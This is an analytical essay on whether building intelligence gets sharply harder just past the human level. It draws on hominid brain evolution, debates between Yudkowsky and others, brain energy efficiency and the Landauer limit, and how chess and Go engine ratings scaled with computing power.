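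Yudkowsky concedes a version of this for runaway sexual selection, in which everyone wants the cleverest mate and a tiny edge in cleverness earns an outsized reward. To the extent that this happened, he says, we should lower our estimate of what the cognitive gains would be worth to an AI working on a scientific problem, where being slightly better earns no such reward. He thinks it takes a "baroque interpretation" of the evidence to get diminishing returns out of it. But intensifying selection on hominid brains is a simple assumption, and he thinks it almost certainly happened.

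Yudkowsky had changed his mind about whether selection pressure rose. In his 2008 post *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* he wrote that natural selection had not sped up, and that one improvement had merely opened the way to the next, so that "we fell up the stairs". If the pressure did rise, the hominids' progress took more effort per year than constant pressure would have supplied. Had the pressure doubled while ability grew no faster, each unit of effort would have produced half as much. In 2013 he answered that growth had sped up as well, so returns could have stayed constant while pressure rose. The results of Püschel and colleagues fit that answer, but nobody knows how much the pressure rose, and comparing it with growth depends on that. The evidence seems good enough to rule out a collapse in returns but not a decline by a factor of two or three.

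Yudkowsky has another test that does not depend on brain size. If each improvement were much harder than the last, species that lagged behind would tend to catch up. Chimpanzees, for instance, should have reached a simple protolanguage in the long time hominids took to go from protolanguage to full grammar. Millions of species are poisonous and none is far ahead of the rest in poison, yet one species is far ahead in thinking. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because humans had close competitors until recently, and the lead is so wide today partly because those competitors died out. Neanderthal brains averaged 1,410 cm³ in the same data that give 1,469 cm³ for fossil *Homo sapiens*, and Tattersall and colleagues find that brains grew independently in at least three lineages of *Homo*.

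### From natural selection to engineers

The hominid record matters for AI only if what was hard for evolution limits what can be hard for engineers. Yudkowsky argues that building intelligence is at most as hard for engineers as it was for evolution. Natural selection can keep a change only if it helps the animals that carry it at the time, so it cannot aim for a design that works only after ten useless steps. Engineers can imagine the whole design, see what is wrong with it and work backwards from the goal.

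His example is the freely rotating wheel, which is highly efficient. Cells have one in ATP synthase, a molecule that helps to supply their energy, but evolution has produced such wheels only a few times because the halfway stages are useless. To show how poor a designer evolution is, he asks the reader to imagine that every 2 per cent improvement in car engines since the Model T had needed a thousand generations to spread, with a 4 per cent chance of spreading at all. People can design far better than this, so reaching intelligence should be no harder for them than it was for evolution. Evolution's advantage is its head start of hundreds of millions of years.

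The effort evolution spent is a reasonable upper limit on the effort engineers would need, but it does not settle the shape of their difficulty curve. If evolution spent 900 units of effort reaching *Homo erectus* and 100 more reaching modern humans, engineers might spend 10 units on the first stretch and 90 on the second. They would use less effort than evolution on both stretches, but their curve would still turn sharply upward at *Homo erectus*, where evolution's did not.

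Yudkowsky discusses almost exactly this case, in which engineers take eighty years to build an AI at the level of *Homo erectus* and then need another ninety to reach *Homo sapiens*. He grants that this could happen, but says he would be astonished. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to get to *Homo erectus* and less than two million to get from there to people. Humans and chimpanzees also share the great majority of their brain architecture, including the cerebral cortex, the cerebellum and the regions that recognise objects. He describes human intelligence as icing on the cake of chimpanzee intelligence, and finds it hard to believe that people could build so much of what humans and chimpanzees share and then be unable to add the rest. He also gives the scenario a low prior probability, as he does other unsupported irregularities.

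The cake argument is persuasive if engineers build something like a brain. In a footnote, Yudkowsky writes that if a visitor from the future told him the two stretches had taken equal time, he would guess that engineers had found a way to match what *Homo erectus* can do without building anything like *Homo erectus*, and that their method did not extend to what *Homo sapiens* can do. Chess programs had already done this in one domain. The footnote leaves a gap in the argument, because AI research has not gone through the stages of animal evolution in order. A method that reaches the human level by another route can have its own difficulties, and hominid history is little help in predicting them.

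### The record ends at the disputed point

Every fossil in the table is at or below the human level, but the dispute is about what comes just above it. Evolution's smooth progress up to that level is therefore not direct evidence of how hard the next step is. Like smooth progress in AI, it is reassuring mainly to people who already thought the whole curve might be smooth.

Exceptional people provide some evidence about what lies past the human level, if that means the level of typical people. Yudkowsky gives the example of John von Neumann, whose brain was less than twice the average size but whose scientific output was far more than twice the average. Within our species, brain size and measured IQ have a correlation of only about 0.3, so differences in size account for at most about 9 per cent of the variation in IQ, and some of that association may come from childhood nutrition or disease.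 The same basic brain design can therefore produce much higher ability than the typical person's. This is evidence about the range between typical people and the best experts, but not about anything beyond it.

The trend toward larger brains breaks at the end of the record. Gingerich finds a slight reduction in brain size since the last ice age. *Neuro-hormonal Regulation Is a Better Indicator of Human Cognitive Abilities* puts the reduction at about 10 per cent, or 100 to 150 millilitres, over the last 10,000 years. PsyPost's *Evolution may have capped human brain size to balance energy costs* reports work by Jeffrey Stibel suggesting that brain size has plateaued or declined over the past 100,000 years.

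If algorithms kept improving while brains shrank, the energy argument's own test seems to count against Yudkowsky. Selection would have been using better algorithms to save energy instead of to support more thinking, as we would expect if returns were diminishing strongly. In a footnote, he accepts that returns may have "leveled off sharply" over very recent history, and he distinguishes two possible reasons. An extra bit of brain may have stopped adding much ability, or extra ability may have stopped adding many children. Only the first is about the difficulty of building intelligence. The second is plausible for people who live in villages and share what they know. Von Neumann, for example, had one child. Difficult births may also have held back head size, though Yudkowsky doubts that this was a hard limit, because some people with unusually large heads were born safely.

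During the earlier plateau, hominid brains barely grew for some 700,000 years, until about 800,000 years ago. They then grew by half, so a pause in brain size is weak evidence of a permanent limit. But that growth may have needed a new food supply or a new way of living, so it's also weak evidence that the present pause will end by itself. Whether living brains face physical limits that machines would escape is a separate question.

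### Was culture a one-time gain?

It took many people working together to reach the Moon. Humans far outnumber chimpanzees, can talk and write, and accumulate knowledge over centuries. If these advantages explain most of the human lead over chimpanzees, then better brains explain less of it than the Moon landing suggests, and the fossil record of brains is weak evidence about how much ability each improvement brought.

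Culture also has something like a threshold, where small improvements in learning can determine whether skills keep vanishing or accumulate. If each learner copies a skill correctly 90 per cent of the time, the skill lasts for about ten hand-overs. At 95 per cent it lasts for about twenty, and at 99 per cent for about a hundred.

If the culture objection is right, the difficulty curve has an easy stretch just below modern people, where small changes to the brain brought enormous gains. Beyond that stretch the curve would return to its old slope, which would look like a sharp upturn to anyone used to the easy part. The bend would fall near the human level because a species that begins to accumulate knowledge will soon be building computers. The argument from coincidence doesn't account for this link between the bend and people.

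Yudkowsky considers arguments on both sides. He argues that knowledge cannot accumulate without brains able to hold it. Even if chimpanzees could pass skills directly from brain to brain, he says, they would probably not understand linear algebra in a million years. He adds that humans may be only just past the threshold for accumulating knowledge. They cannot copy a complete skill from one head to another or make a thousand duplicates of Einstein, and AIs might do both. But he acknowledges that going from no accumulation to a little might matter far more than going from a little to a lot, in which case humans have already made most of the gain.

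He finds that hard to reconcile with the printing press and the industrial revolution. If speech and writing were the great one-time gain, these later advances should not have seemed to bring even larger returns. Every invention is a one-time gain, and he sees no justification for expecting inventions to run out at any particular point. He is willing to believe that hominids crossed important thresholds, but he doubts that such a young species has already passed all the big ones.

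The archaeological timing partly supports both sides. Ben-Dor and Barkai report that the number of steps needed to make a stone tool stayed nearly flat until about 600,000 years ago and then rose. Brains had begun growing about 2 million years ago, so the first spurt of growth came with little visible accumulation of technique, and better brains were apparently worth having anyway. Over the last 10,000 years, however, human abilities have grown enormously while brains have shrunk.

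In an online conversation (Ngo and Yudkowsky, 2021), the AI researcher Richard Ngo said he had once found it fairly convincing that since humans advanced rapidly by biological standards, AIs will too. After looking at the details, he thought the human leap came partly from a sharp cultural shift that will not occur when people train AIs. He suggested that culture was a sharp threshold for humans because they had no other intelligent species to learn from. AIs will have people to learn from, and people will do whatever the AIs cannot yet do, which he thought should make AI progress smoother.

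Yudkowsky answered that AI will have other factors that humans lack, above all that engineers can run more and more of an AI, while human brains "don't scale and mesh". He said that human history looks complicated because we know it, and that the history of AI will turn out to have strange thresholds of its own. This is a fair reply to Ngo, but it gives weaker support to the claim that difficulty has no sharp upturn, since a history full of unforeseen thresholds could contain obstacles as well as shortcuts.

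Ngo's point is mainly about speed. If machines receive human culture from the start, their progress has no sudden cultural jump, and so no unusually easy period after which difficulty could rise back to normal. The rise that the culture objection predicts would appear in AI only if human knowledge similarly made machines' progress easier at first, then stopped doing so once they had absorbed what people know.

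### Observers and hard steps

People can study the evolution of intelligence only on a planet where it succeeded. Perhaps getting from apes to people was extremely unlikely, and nobody exists to notice on the billions of planets where it failed. If so, the smooth hominid record would reflect luck and wouldn't show that the step was easy. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom analysed this problem in 2012, and Yudkowsky summarises their findings with an example about lockpickers.

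Each lockpicker in a large crowd has five hours to open five locks. Every lock takes ten hours or more on average, and some take a hundred. The lucky few who open all five spend about as long on the hard locks as on the very hard ones, because anyone who spent a typical time on either ran out of time. The times at which they open the locks are therefore spread roughly evenly over the five hours.

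Suppose the history of life contained five hard steps, meaning steps that were very unlikely in the time available, scattered at random over 4 billion years. The chance that a particular one took less than 5 million years is about 0.6 per cent, so the evolution of people from *Australopithecus* was much too quick to be a plausible hard step. For the 50 million years or so from mouse-like ancestors to people, the chance is about 6 per cent, which agrees with Yudkowsky's judgement that a hard step there is improbable though not quite impossible. The origin of life and the first complex cells are better candidates.

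This rules out extreme luck in hominid evolution, but not moderate difficulty. A step that takes evolution 3 million years on average would fit what we see. A step that was hard for evolution may also be easy for engineers, as the wheel was. Yudkowsky warns that if many different self-improving AIs all got stuck at the same point below the level of a mouse, that point might be a hidden hard step, and the first AI to get past it might find the rest of the way to the human level easy. He is not very confident in this advice, which rests on a complicated argument. The lockpicker argument also has no bearing on whether the next step above humans is hard, because people would be here to look back either way.

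## Is the human brain close to a limit on intelligence?

If the human brain is already close to the limit for any thinking system, building intelligence must get sharply harder just past the human level, however unlikely that seemed in advance. The fossil record ends with us, so it cannot show whether the brain is near such a limit, but biologists and engineers know a good deal about the brain's speed, size and power supply. In this section, the human level means the ability of the best experts. People such as von Neumann have shown that intelligence can exceed the typical person's, so the question is whether there is a limit near the top of the human range.

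### What a machine could have that a brain lacks

The table compares the brain with ordinary electronics. The speeds come from Jacob Cannell's essay *Brain Efficiency*. Cannell believes the brain is close to a physical limit, and so has no motive to make it look slow.

| | Human brain | Electronic machine |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest switching | about 1,000 times a second | about 1 billion times a second |
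| Fastest signals | about 100 metres a second | about half the speed of light |
| Power | about 20 watts | whatever its owners can supply and cool |
| Size | a head that fits through the birth canal | a large building, if necessary |
| Copying a trained mind | impossible | copying a file |

Electronics are about a million times faster in the first two rows. A mind that thought a million times faster than ours would do a century of thinking in 53 minutes.

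Cannell warns against inferring that a machine with parts a million times faster than the brain's would think a million times faster. By his estimate, a single graphics chip from 2021 can do about as many operations per second as the brain, but it has less than a thousandth of the memory needed to hold a network of the brain's size. The network fits on about 1,000 chips, which can run 1,000 copies of it at roughly human speed but cannot run one copy a thousand times faster. He also calculates that a brain-like machine running at a billion steps a second would draw about 10 megawatts, as much as half a million human brains. Still, a machine can use more power to run faster, which a brain cannot do.

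Energy use and childbirth both limit the size of the human brain. The brain makes up 2 per cent of an adult's body mass, but in newborns it takes 60 per cent of the body's energy (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021, *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge*). Upright walking keeps the birth canal narrow, which limits the size of a baby's head. A skull with twice the volume would be only 26 per cent wider, but for most of human history even a slightly wider head could kill mother and child.

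Working memory holds what a person is thinking about at the moment, and psychologists usually put its capacity at four to seven unrelated items. To multiply 384 by 617 by the school method, a person has to keep 2,688, 3,840 and 230,400 in mind, a total of 14 digits, and then add them. This is why most people cannot do it without paper. A calculator can, so the difficulty comes from human memory and not from arithmetic itself.

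Finally, each human expert has to learn from the beginning. If training takes 25 years, 1,000 experts need 25,000 years of training in total. The AI theorist Hutter (2012) points out in *Can Intelligence Explode?* that for a mind made of software, the main cost is developing the first one, after which copies need only memory and computing power. But he doubts that numbers alone bring intelligence, and he sees no clear link between how many individuals take part in a decision and how good it is.

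The limits on human intelligence come mostly from neurons, skulls and childhood. Laughlin's *The influence of metabolic energy on neural computation* (2013) describes neurons as "feeble" devices whose low energy density restricts how much they can signal and how cleanly. Yudkowsky adds that people achieved everything from farming to computers without being able to enlarge their brains, speed up their neurons or rewrite the low-level algorithms their neurons run. Machines have different limits, such as memory and heat, and there is no obvious reason for those limits to begin at the same level of intelligence.

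The hardware figures show a lot of room to increase speed, size and number, but they leave open how much better the algorithms could get. A dog's brain sped up a million times would presumably still not do algebra, and Hutter points out that people are more intelligent than dogs without being faster. He also notes that a sped-up mind sees less of the world for each hour it spends thinking, so it may run short of information.

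### Has evolution already taken the easy gains?

One argument for a limit comes from Yudkowsky himself, who proposed in *Algernon's Law* (1996) that "any simple major enhancement to human intelligence is a net evolutionary disadvantage". The name comes from *Flowers for Algernon*, a story in which surgery turns a mouse and then a man into short-lived geniuses. If a simple mutation had made people much cleverer without any drawback, its carriers would have had more children and it would have spread long ago. So any simple change that still seems available probably has a drawback. The essayist Gwern Branwen, who calls this the Algernon Argument according to *What is Algernon's Law?*, uses it to explain why most drugs meant to sharpen the mind disappoint.

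Bostrom and Sandberg made a similar point in *The Wisdom of Nature*, and the 2021 paper updates it. They argue that anyone who proposes to improve the human body should have to answer the question "why have we not already evolved to be that way?" Bostrom and colleagues accept three kinds of answer.

The first is that a larger brain is less of a burden now than it was when humans evolved. A brain 50% larger, running on 30 watts instead of 20, would need about 200 more kilocalories a day, or two bananas. That would have been a serious burden for a forager in a bad season but is trivial for a modern office worker. Surgeons can also deliver large-headed babies by caesarean section. Sleep is a harder case because it does more than save energy, and nobody fully understands what else it does. A drug that lets people sleep less therefore doesn't clearly pass the test.

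Another answer is that evolution could not produce greater intelligence, because it lacked the materials or because the intermediate stages were useless. The last is that evolution selected for reproductive success, with little specific selection for mathematics or reading. Bostrom and colleagues would not be surprised if fairly minor changes to the brain greatly improved both abilities, even if they also worsened, say, the sense of smell.

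All three answers apply to machines. They run on grid electricity, and engineers can build them from materials that no cell can make and choose what to select for. Algernon's Law is therefore a good reason to doubt that a pill could make people much smarter, but a poor reason to doubt that machines could exceed human intelligence.

Better algorithms may still leave room for intelligence above the human level. Evolution might be expected to have found any that need no extra calories, but it may have missed those that neurons are too slow to use. One reader of *Brain Efficiency* imagines a method of recognising images that needs far fewer operations in total but must do 1,000 of them one after another. Neurons fire at most 1,000 times a second, so they would need at least a second per image, which is too long to recognise a predator. A chip would need about a microsecond. Cannell replies that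 such methods spend a lot of energy fetching data from distant memory, so methods that do many things at once, close to where the data are stored, usually use less energy. That saving matters less for a machine than for an animal that has to hunt for its energy.

### Energy and the Landauer limit

Cannell argues that the brain computes about as efficiently as physics allows. The argument starts from the Landauer limit, the least energy needed to erase one bit of information. Erasing a bit means setting it to 0, whether it was 0 or 1 before. Information is never lost under the laws of physics, so the information about the bit's earlier value has to go into the surroundings, as heat. The minimum heat is *kT* ln 2, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and *T* is the temperature. At body temperature, about 310 kelvin, this is 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so a 20-watt brain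 could erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second.

Working out how close the brain comes to the limit requires knowing the minimum resources its computing would need. Cannell reaches an answer in three steps.

1. He argues that a bit which has to withstand random noise needs about 1 electronvolt, or some 50 times the Landauer limit.
2. Brains are mostly wiring. He charges about that much energy for every nanometre a signal travels, and gets 0.1 to 1 watt for the whole brain.
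3. Synapses, the junctions between neurons, multiply signals in analogue form, with thousands of charged particles standing for each number. Doing this precisely enough costs another 0.1 to 1 watt.

He takes the brain's power to be 10 watts, so by his figures the brain is within about a factor of ten of the best possible.

*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, a reply to Cannell, disputes all three steps of the argument. A reliable bit does have to hold more energy than an unreliable one, but a machine can recover most of that energy when it erases the bit. Moving a bit does not erase it, so it need not use energy. A hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy, and superconducting wires are a more practical example. Multiplication also does not have to be analogue. By the reply's estimate, an analogue multiplication takes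 about 6,000 electronvolts on Cannell's assumptions, while the thermodynamic minimum for the same calculation in digital form is below 0.32 electronvolts.

Cannell answered that he had always meant ordinary computers, which lose their bit energy as heat, and agreed that he should say "limits for conventional computation". Reversible computers, which would recover the energy, may never be practical at room temperature. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Michael Frank* (2020), Frank, who works on reversible computers, estimates that the field has received tens of millions of dollars over several decades, against trillions for ordinary computing. This gap in funding is a reason to think such machines are far off, but also a reason not to treat the lack of progress as evidence that they are impossible.

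Real neurons don't appear to operate close to the Landauer limit. *Brain activity and cognition* (a review of energy and information in the brain) gives the energy used per bit of visual information in blowflies as 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules, or about 10,000 molecules of ATP, the cell's fuel. These figures don't match, since 10,000 molecules yield less than 10⁻¹⁵ joules, but even the lower one is more than 100,000 times the limit. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020), the physicist Jess Riedel thought it very unlikely that the brain computes anywhere near the limit. In *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), Wolpert likewise did not expect a neuron to be near the limit when it sends one bit down its axon.

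By contrast, in the newer *Highly energy-efficient information-handling dynamics of the brain*, Ma and Guo (2026) estimate that the brain spends only 1.26 times the Landauer limit on computing and communication, an efficiency of 79 per cent. They simulated clusters of model neurons arranged on spheres, the largest with 15,600 neurons, and extrapolated to a whole brain with the computing power of 78,000 modern graphics chips, whereas Cannell puts it at roughly one. With his figure, their method would give an efficiency nearer 0.001 per cent, though the comparison is crude because they count higher-precision operations than he does.

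These two defences of the brain's efficiency contradict each other. Ma and Guo claim that the brain does a vast amount of computing at close to the minimum possible energy per operation, while Cannell claims that it does far less computing and that the minimum is much higher. Until someone establishes how much computing the brain does, no figure for its efficiency deserves much weight.

If Cannell is nevertheless right that the brain is near the limit of efficiency, engineers will have used up most of the available hardware improvement by the time they match it, whereas if the brain were a million times less efficient than the best possible chip, they would still have a million-fold improvement left. A brain near the limit would therefore give a reason for easy progress to end around the human level, so the argument from coincidence doesn't count against this possibility.

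Any such limit applies to thought per joule, and a machine can use more than the brain's 20 watts. Birds fly further per calorie than aircraft, as one commenter on *Brain Efficiency* observes, but people still cross the Atlantic by jet. Cannell's 1,000 copies on 1,000 chips would draw about a megawatt, or 1 kilowatt per copy. At 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, each copy's electricity would cost less than $900 a year, and Cannell himself says that human workers cost tens of thousands of times as much as the energy they run on. Heat is also less of an obstacle than it seems. Another commenter points out that water moving at 100 metres a second through pipes with a total cross-section of 0.01 square metres could carry away 400 megawatts, forty times what Cannell's billion-hertz brain would give off.

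A third commenter asked whether the same argument would show that animal brains are close to optimal. It would, at least roughly, since a mouse's neurons work much like ours. But a mouse is far below the highest ability that evolution could reach with neurons, so a brain can be close to the limit on efficiency without being close to a limit on intelligence.

### Universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch has a different reason for thinking that no higher kind of mind exists. He regards people as universal explainers, able to understand anything that anyone can explain. On this view, the great step in the history of minds was becoming able to explain anything, and no further step of that kind is possible. A mind that seemed to be above ours would only have more speed and memory, and people can add both with paper and computers.

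People belong to the same computational class as ordinary computers and, as Chalmers points out, mice and apes, so belonging to it does not make them special. Deutsch can accept most of this. He thinks the important difference is between apes and people, and that it lies in the ability to explain things, which takes more than computation.

But that means he needs more than the theory of computation to support the claim that people can understand every explanation. Someone with enough paper could carry out every step of a program that plays superb chess without understanding why any of its moves were good, so being able to run any procedure does not guarantee understanding it. The best support is probably the record of science, in which people have come to understand quarks and curved space with brains that evolved for neither. But that record includes only what people have managed to understand,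 so if there were explanations beyond us, we would not expect to find them there.

Even if Deutsch is right, his argument is only about what people can eventually understand. A mathematician who took ten seconds to check each step of a 10-million-step proof would need about fourteen years of full-time work to check it all, and finding the proof would probably take much longer. A machine that checked a million steps a second would need ten seconds. People could understand the proof, but the machine would still be far more able for most purposes. The same is true of a machine that could keep a whole library in mind, or run 10,000 copies of itself, each trying a different approach. Yudkowsky's definition of intelligence includes efficiency, so by that definition a faster mind is more intelligent, and the universality of human understanding puts no upper limit on intelligence.

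### Peaks and leaps

Human intelligence may be stuck on a local peak. Suppose that a bigger brain alone would have given our ancestors 2 per cent fewer offspring, because more births went wrong, and that a wider birth canal alone would have given them 1 per cent fewer, because it made walking harder. The two changes together would have given them 3 per cent more. If the changes arose one at a time, selection would have eliminated each of them. A brain has many parts that have adapted to one another, so traps like this could be common.

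The example also shows why it matters that, as Chalmers stresses, minds can vary in many dimensions. A design that is stuck when only two of them can change may not be stuck when a third can. Babies could also be born with small heads and do more of their growing afterwards, which avoids the limit set by the birth canal. Human babies already do much of their growing after birth, though Bostrom and colleagues note that prolonging this growth was riskier for our ancestors than it would be now.

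Chalmers also says that designers are not confined to small steps, because they can see a promising design some way off and leap to it. If a design has 1,000 features and the improvement requires changing five particular ones at once, there are about 8 trillion combinations to try, so leaping blindly is hopeless. Engineers have to understand enough to guess which features go together. Chalmers allows that there may be designs that neither small steps nor leaps would reach, but he thinks that the two together can take us far beyond ordinary human capacities. That seems likely to me, because in other technologies people have often jumped to designs that evolution never found, though nobody has shown it for minds.

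Natural selection favors having more offspring, so at most it has put people on a peak of reproductive success. Some changes that reduce the number of offspring could still increase intelligence, and an engineer is free to make them. A project also starts from the human peak only if it builds on a human being, for example by emulating a brain or editing its genes. Other machines start somewhere else, possibly on a hill with a lower top. Systems that learn from human work may be an intermediate case, which has to be settled by looking at their own record.

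### Tasks that no mind can do much better

An attentive adult can play noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) perfectly, so no superintelligence could do better. Hutter uses the game to show that intelligence can have an upper bound. In a world made up only of noughts and crosses, an intelligence explosion would be impossible, however fast computers became.

Hutter then turns to chess. Perfect play exists in chess as well, but finding it by searching every line to the end is not feasible, so players can keep getting closer to the ceiling without reaching it. Hutter thinks the universe might contain enough matter to build a perfect chess player but probably not a perfect Go player, and that even harder games are easy to invent. So a task's ceiling can be anywhere from the level of a bright child to one that nothing physical could reach.

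Forecasting chaotic systems has a ceiling of another kind. In such a system, small errors in measuring the present grow exponentially. Suppose that they double every two days. Measuring ten times as accurately then makes the forecast useful for about 6.6 days longer, a thousand times as accurately for 20 days, and a million times as accurately for 40. A cleverer forecaster with the same instruments gains nothing once the method is as good as the data allow. People with good computers may already be fairly near the ceiling for some forecasts of this type. (A mind that could not predict a system might still learn to steer it, or to need the forecast less.)

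These ceilings limit what intelligence can achieve at a task, which is not quite the same as making intelligence harder to build. The difference matters less if ability means performance across many tasks, as it does on the Legg–Hutter score. That score lies between 0 and 1, and the highest possible score belongs to AIXI, an ideal agent that no computer can fully run. Hutter finds no good argument that humans are near the top of the scale and doubts that we are, but he says he cannot rule it out. Even if we are, a tiny advantage in score might decide who wins a competition, as a split second can in a race.

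Averaging over a mix of tasks can also make people look closer to the limit than they are. Suppose experts get full marks on 50 of a test's 100 tasks and 20 per cent on the rest. Their average is 60 per cent, so a perfect mind would score less than twice as high overall, but it would score five times as high on the 50 tasks where experts have room to improve.

### Near limits and far ones

The closest limits above human intelligence apply to brains and would not hold back a machine of a different design. Skull size, birth, a forager's diet and Algernon's Law may all leave little room for a simple change that makes people smarter, and a local peak would prevent further improvement of the human brain in small steps.

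In easy games and some forecasts, the best human experts already perform at or near the highest level a machine could reach, but each of these ceilings applies only to its own task. They would amount to a general limit only if most important tasks were like noughts and crosses, and mathematics, engineering and AI research do not seem to be. If Deutsch is right about universality, the last change in *kind* comes exactly at the human level, but speed, memory and numbers could still grow far beyond it.

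Energy is the hardest limit to assess. The Landauer limit on its own probably allows far greater efficiency than the brain's, and reversible machines could in principle use less energy than that limit implies. Cannell's narrower limit on conventional chips may be close to the brain's efficiency. If it is, the energy needed for a given amount of thinking would stop falling at about the point where machines match the brain's efficiency, and ten times as much thinking would take about ten times as much power. For anyone relying on cheaper hardware, the difficulty of building intelligence could then start rising more steeply near the human level and keep doing so. Better algorithms could offset this, but none of these arguments gives a figure for how much algorithms can improve.

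## Did progress slow when machines passed the best players at chess and Go?

We can't get a clear figure from physics for how far algorithms can improve, but chess and Go provide some evidence. People have been writing programs for both games for more than fifty years, and the rating scales extend above the human champions. If difficulty rose sharply just past the human level, here meaning the ability of the best players or experts, the ratings of the strongest programs should have risen more slowly once they passed it.

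Chess players are rated on the Elo scale, where the gap between two players' ratings gives the expected result. A player with a lead of *D* points should score 1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400)) per game, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as half. Equal players score 50 per cent each. A lead of 100 points gives 64 per cent, 200 gives 76 and 400 gives 91. A beginner has about 800 points and an average player 1500. The highest rating any person had reached by 2020 was 2882, by the champion Magnus Carlsen in 2014. The scale has no maximum, so a program that scores 91 per cent against Carlsen is rated 400 points above him, and a program that scores 91 per cent against that one is rated 800 above him.

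### Chess ratings, year by year

Alex Bernstein's 1957 program was the first that could play a complete game of chess. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts the program's rating at about 800 points, a figure from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who gave no source. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, which examined 200 million positions a second, beat Garry Kasparov in a match.

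A short match does not settle which player is stronger, so AI Impacts dates the point when chess programs passed the best humans to 2006, when a program called Rybka reached 2902 on a Swedish rating list. By then the top program rating had risen about 2,100 points in 49 years, or 43 a year. By July 2020 it had reached 3558, a gain of 47 points a year since 2006. About 120 of those later points came from a switch to a faster test computer in 2008, but faster computers had also supplied much of the earlier gain.

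*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) found that chess programs had improved fairly smoothly for four decades, by about 50 rating points a year, then jumped sharply in 2008 and barely improved for the next five years. A sharp rise in difficulty past the human level would look like this at first. Some of the stall may be an artefact, since the rating lists changed their methods in those years, and it did not last. By 2021 the team behind Stockfish, a free chess engine, had reported gains of about 80 points a year over the previous five years.

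These ratings reflect both better software and faster machines. Computer Chess Index (2026) runs every recent version of Stockfish on the same ordinary processor, so the gains in the table come from software alone.

| Version | Fast games (8 seconds a side) | Slower games (2 min 24 s a side) |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 8, November 2016 | 3032 | 3309 |
| Stockfish 12, September 2020 | 3326 | 3530 |
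| Stockfish 18, January 2026 | 3553 | 3665 |
| Gain per year, 2016–2020 | 77 | 58 |
| Gain per year, 2020–2026 | 42 | 25 |

Chess engines have improved roughly half as fast in the 2020s as they did before. The slowdown began about fourteen years after engines passed the best human players, when they were something like 600 rating points ahead. That gap is a rough estimate because engine lists rate engines against one another and not against people. Engines are still improving, and Stockfish 19, which came out later in 2026, gained up to 44 points over its predecessor, according to the Stockfish team.

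### Chess ratings, per unit of effort

A steady gain per year does not mean that each step was equally hard, because the effort was growing. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) covers chess programs from 1957 to 2019. The computing power the programs used grew by 38 per cent a year, about a hundred-million-fold over the period. Each tenfold increase went with a gain of 242 Elo points, or 73 points per doubling. A program rated 73 points above its opponent scores about 60 per cent against it.

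Chess programs need so much more computing power to improve because they look ahead. If each player had ten possible moves, a program would have to examine 10,000 positions to look four moves ahead and a million to look six ahead. The difficulty curve for chess, measured in computing power, is therefore roughly exponential. A program that reaches 2800 points on one unit of computing power would need 10 units to reach 3042 and 100 to reach 3284. Returns diminish steeply, but they also did when the programs were weak.

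A single straight line fits the whole record, both below and above champion level, and accounts for 88 per cent of the variation. But the programs typically fall about 180 points above or below the line, so a modest bend could go unnoticed. The fit also attributes to computing power the gains from anything that improved alongside it, including software. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, which ran old and new versions of Stockfish against each other, puts computing power's share of the improvement at only 30 to 50 per cent.

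A cleaner test keeps the program fixed and changes only its thinking time. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, a 2021 blog post, describes matches in which Stockfish 8 played against itself with half the thinking time, then with the time halved again, for twelve halvings in all. The individual steps are noisy, so the table averages them in pairs.

| Rating range | Average gain per doubling |
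|---|---|
| 1903 to 2439 | 268 |
| 2439 to 2802 | 182 |
| 2802 to 3030 | 114 |
| 3030 to 3205 | 88 |
| 3205 to 3268 | 32 |
| 3268 to 3302 | 17 |

The gain shrinks by about a third from one row to the next, including at the champions' level, between the second and third rows. The biggest drop, almost two-thirds, comes at around 3200.

Where that drop occurs depends on the program, so its position at 3200, only a few hundred points above Carlsen, doesn't by itself show a sharp upturn in difficulty just past the human level. Another engine, Houdini 3, kept gaining 70 points or more per doubling until it was examining about four times as many positions per move. In the 1970s Ken Thompson, who built the chess machine Belle, found a slowdown far below the level of the champions. Looking one move further ahead was worth about 200 points between 1400 and 2000, and less above that. Each program seems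 to reach a point where more searching helps less, and that point is higher for better programs.

Draws also compress the top of the Elo scale. If a perfect player drew 90 per cent of its games against an engine and won the rest, it would score 55 per cent, a lead of only 35 Elo points. A contributor to *Doubling of time control*, a discussion among chess programmers, guessed that at around 3700 to 3800 points every game between copies of an engine would be a draw, and doubling the thinking time would add nothing. If so, part of the slowdown in the 2020s reflects how little room is left in chess, which makes it weaker evidence about how hard engines are to improve. Differences between versions are still easy to see when each opening is played from both sides. Stockfish 19 won more than three times as many of these pairs of games as it lost.

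### Go

Go was much harder for machines than chess. Its amateur ranks run from 30 kyu, for a beginner, up to 1 kyu and then from 1 dan upward, and professionals have a separate series of ranks above these. A weaker player can start with extra stones on the board, and the number needed for an even game measures the gap in skill.

In the 1990s Go programs were far weaker than the best human players. A Taiwanese prize offered money to programs that could beat strong young players with fewer and fewer extra stones. The winning handicap fell from seventeen stones to thirteen in one year, but did not fall at all over another three years. Handtalk, the best program of 1997, won its prize by beating an eleven-year-old with an eleven-stone head start.

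More computing power could not fix this. Programmers had written their own knowledge of Go into the programs, and some of these programs "literally did not know what to do with extra computing power", according to *Why our universe has already had its one and only foom*. Monte Carlo tree search, which arrived in 2006, gave programs a way to use that power. A program using this method plays many quick games to the end from each promising move and spends more time on the moves that win more often. It gets better when it can play more games. In a 2008 experiment that Grace reports, each doubling of computing power added something like 100 points, with smaller gains further up.

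This history looks like a lump in the difficulty curve. Researchers needed a new method, and progress was fairly steady once they had it. But the lump was at the level of a weak amateur, far below the champions.

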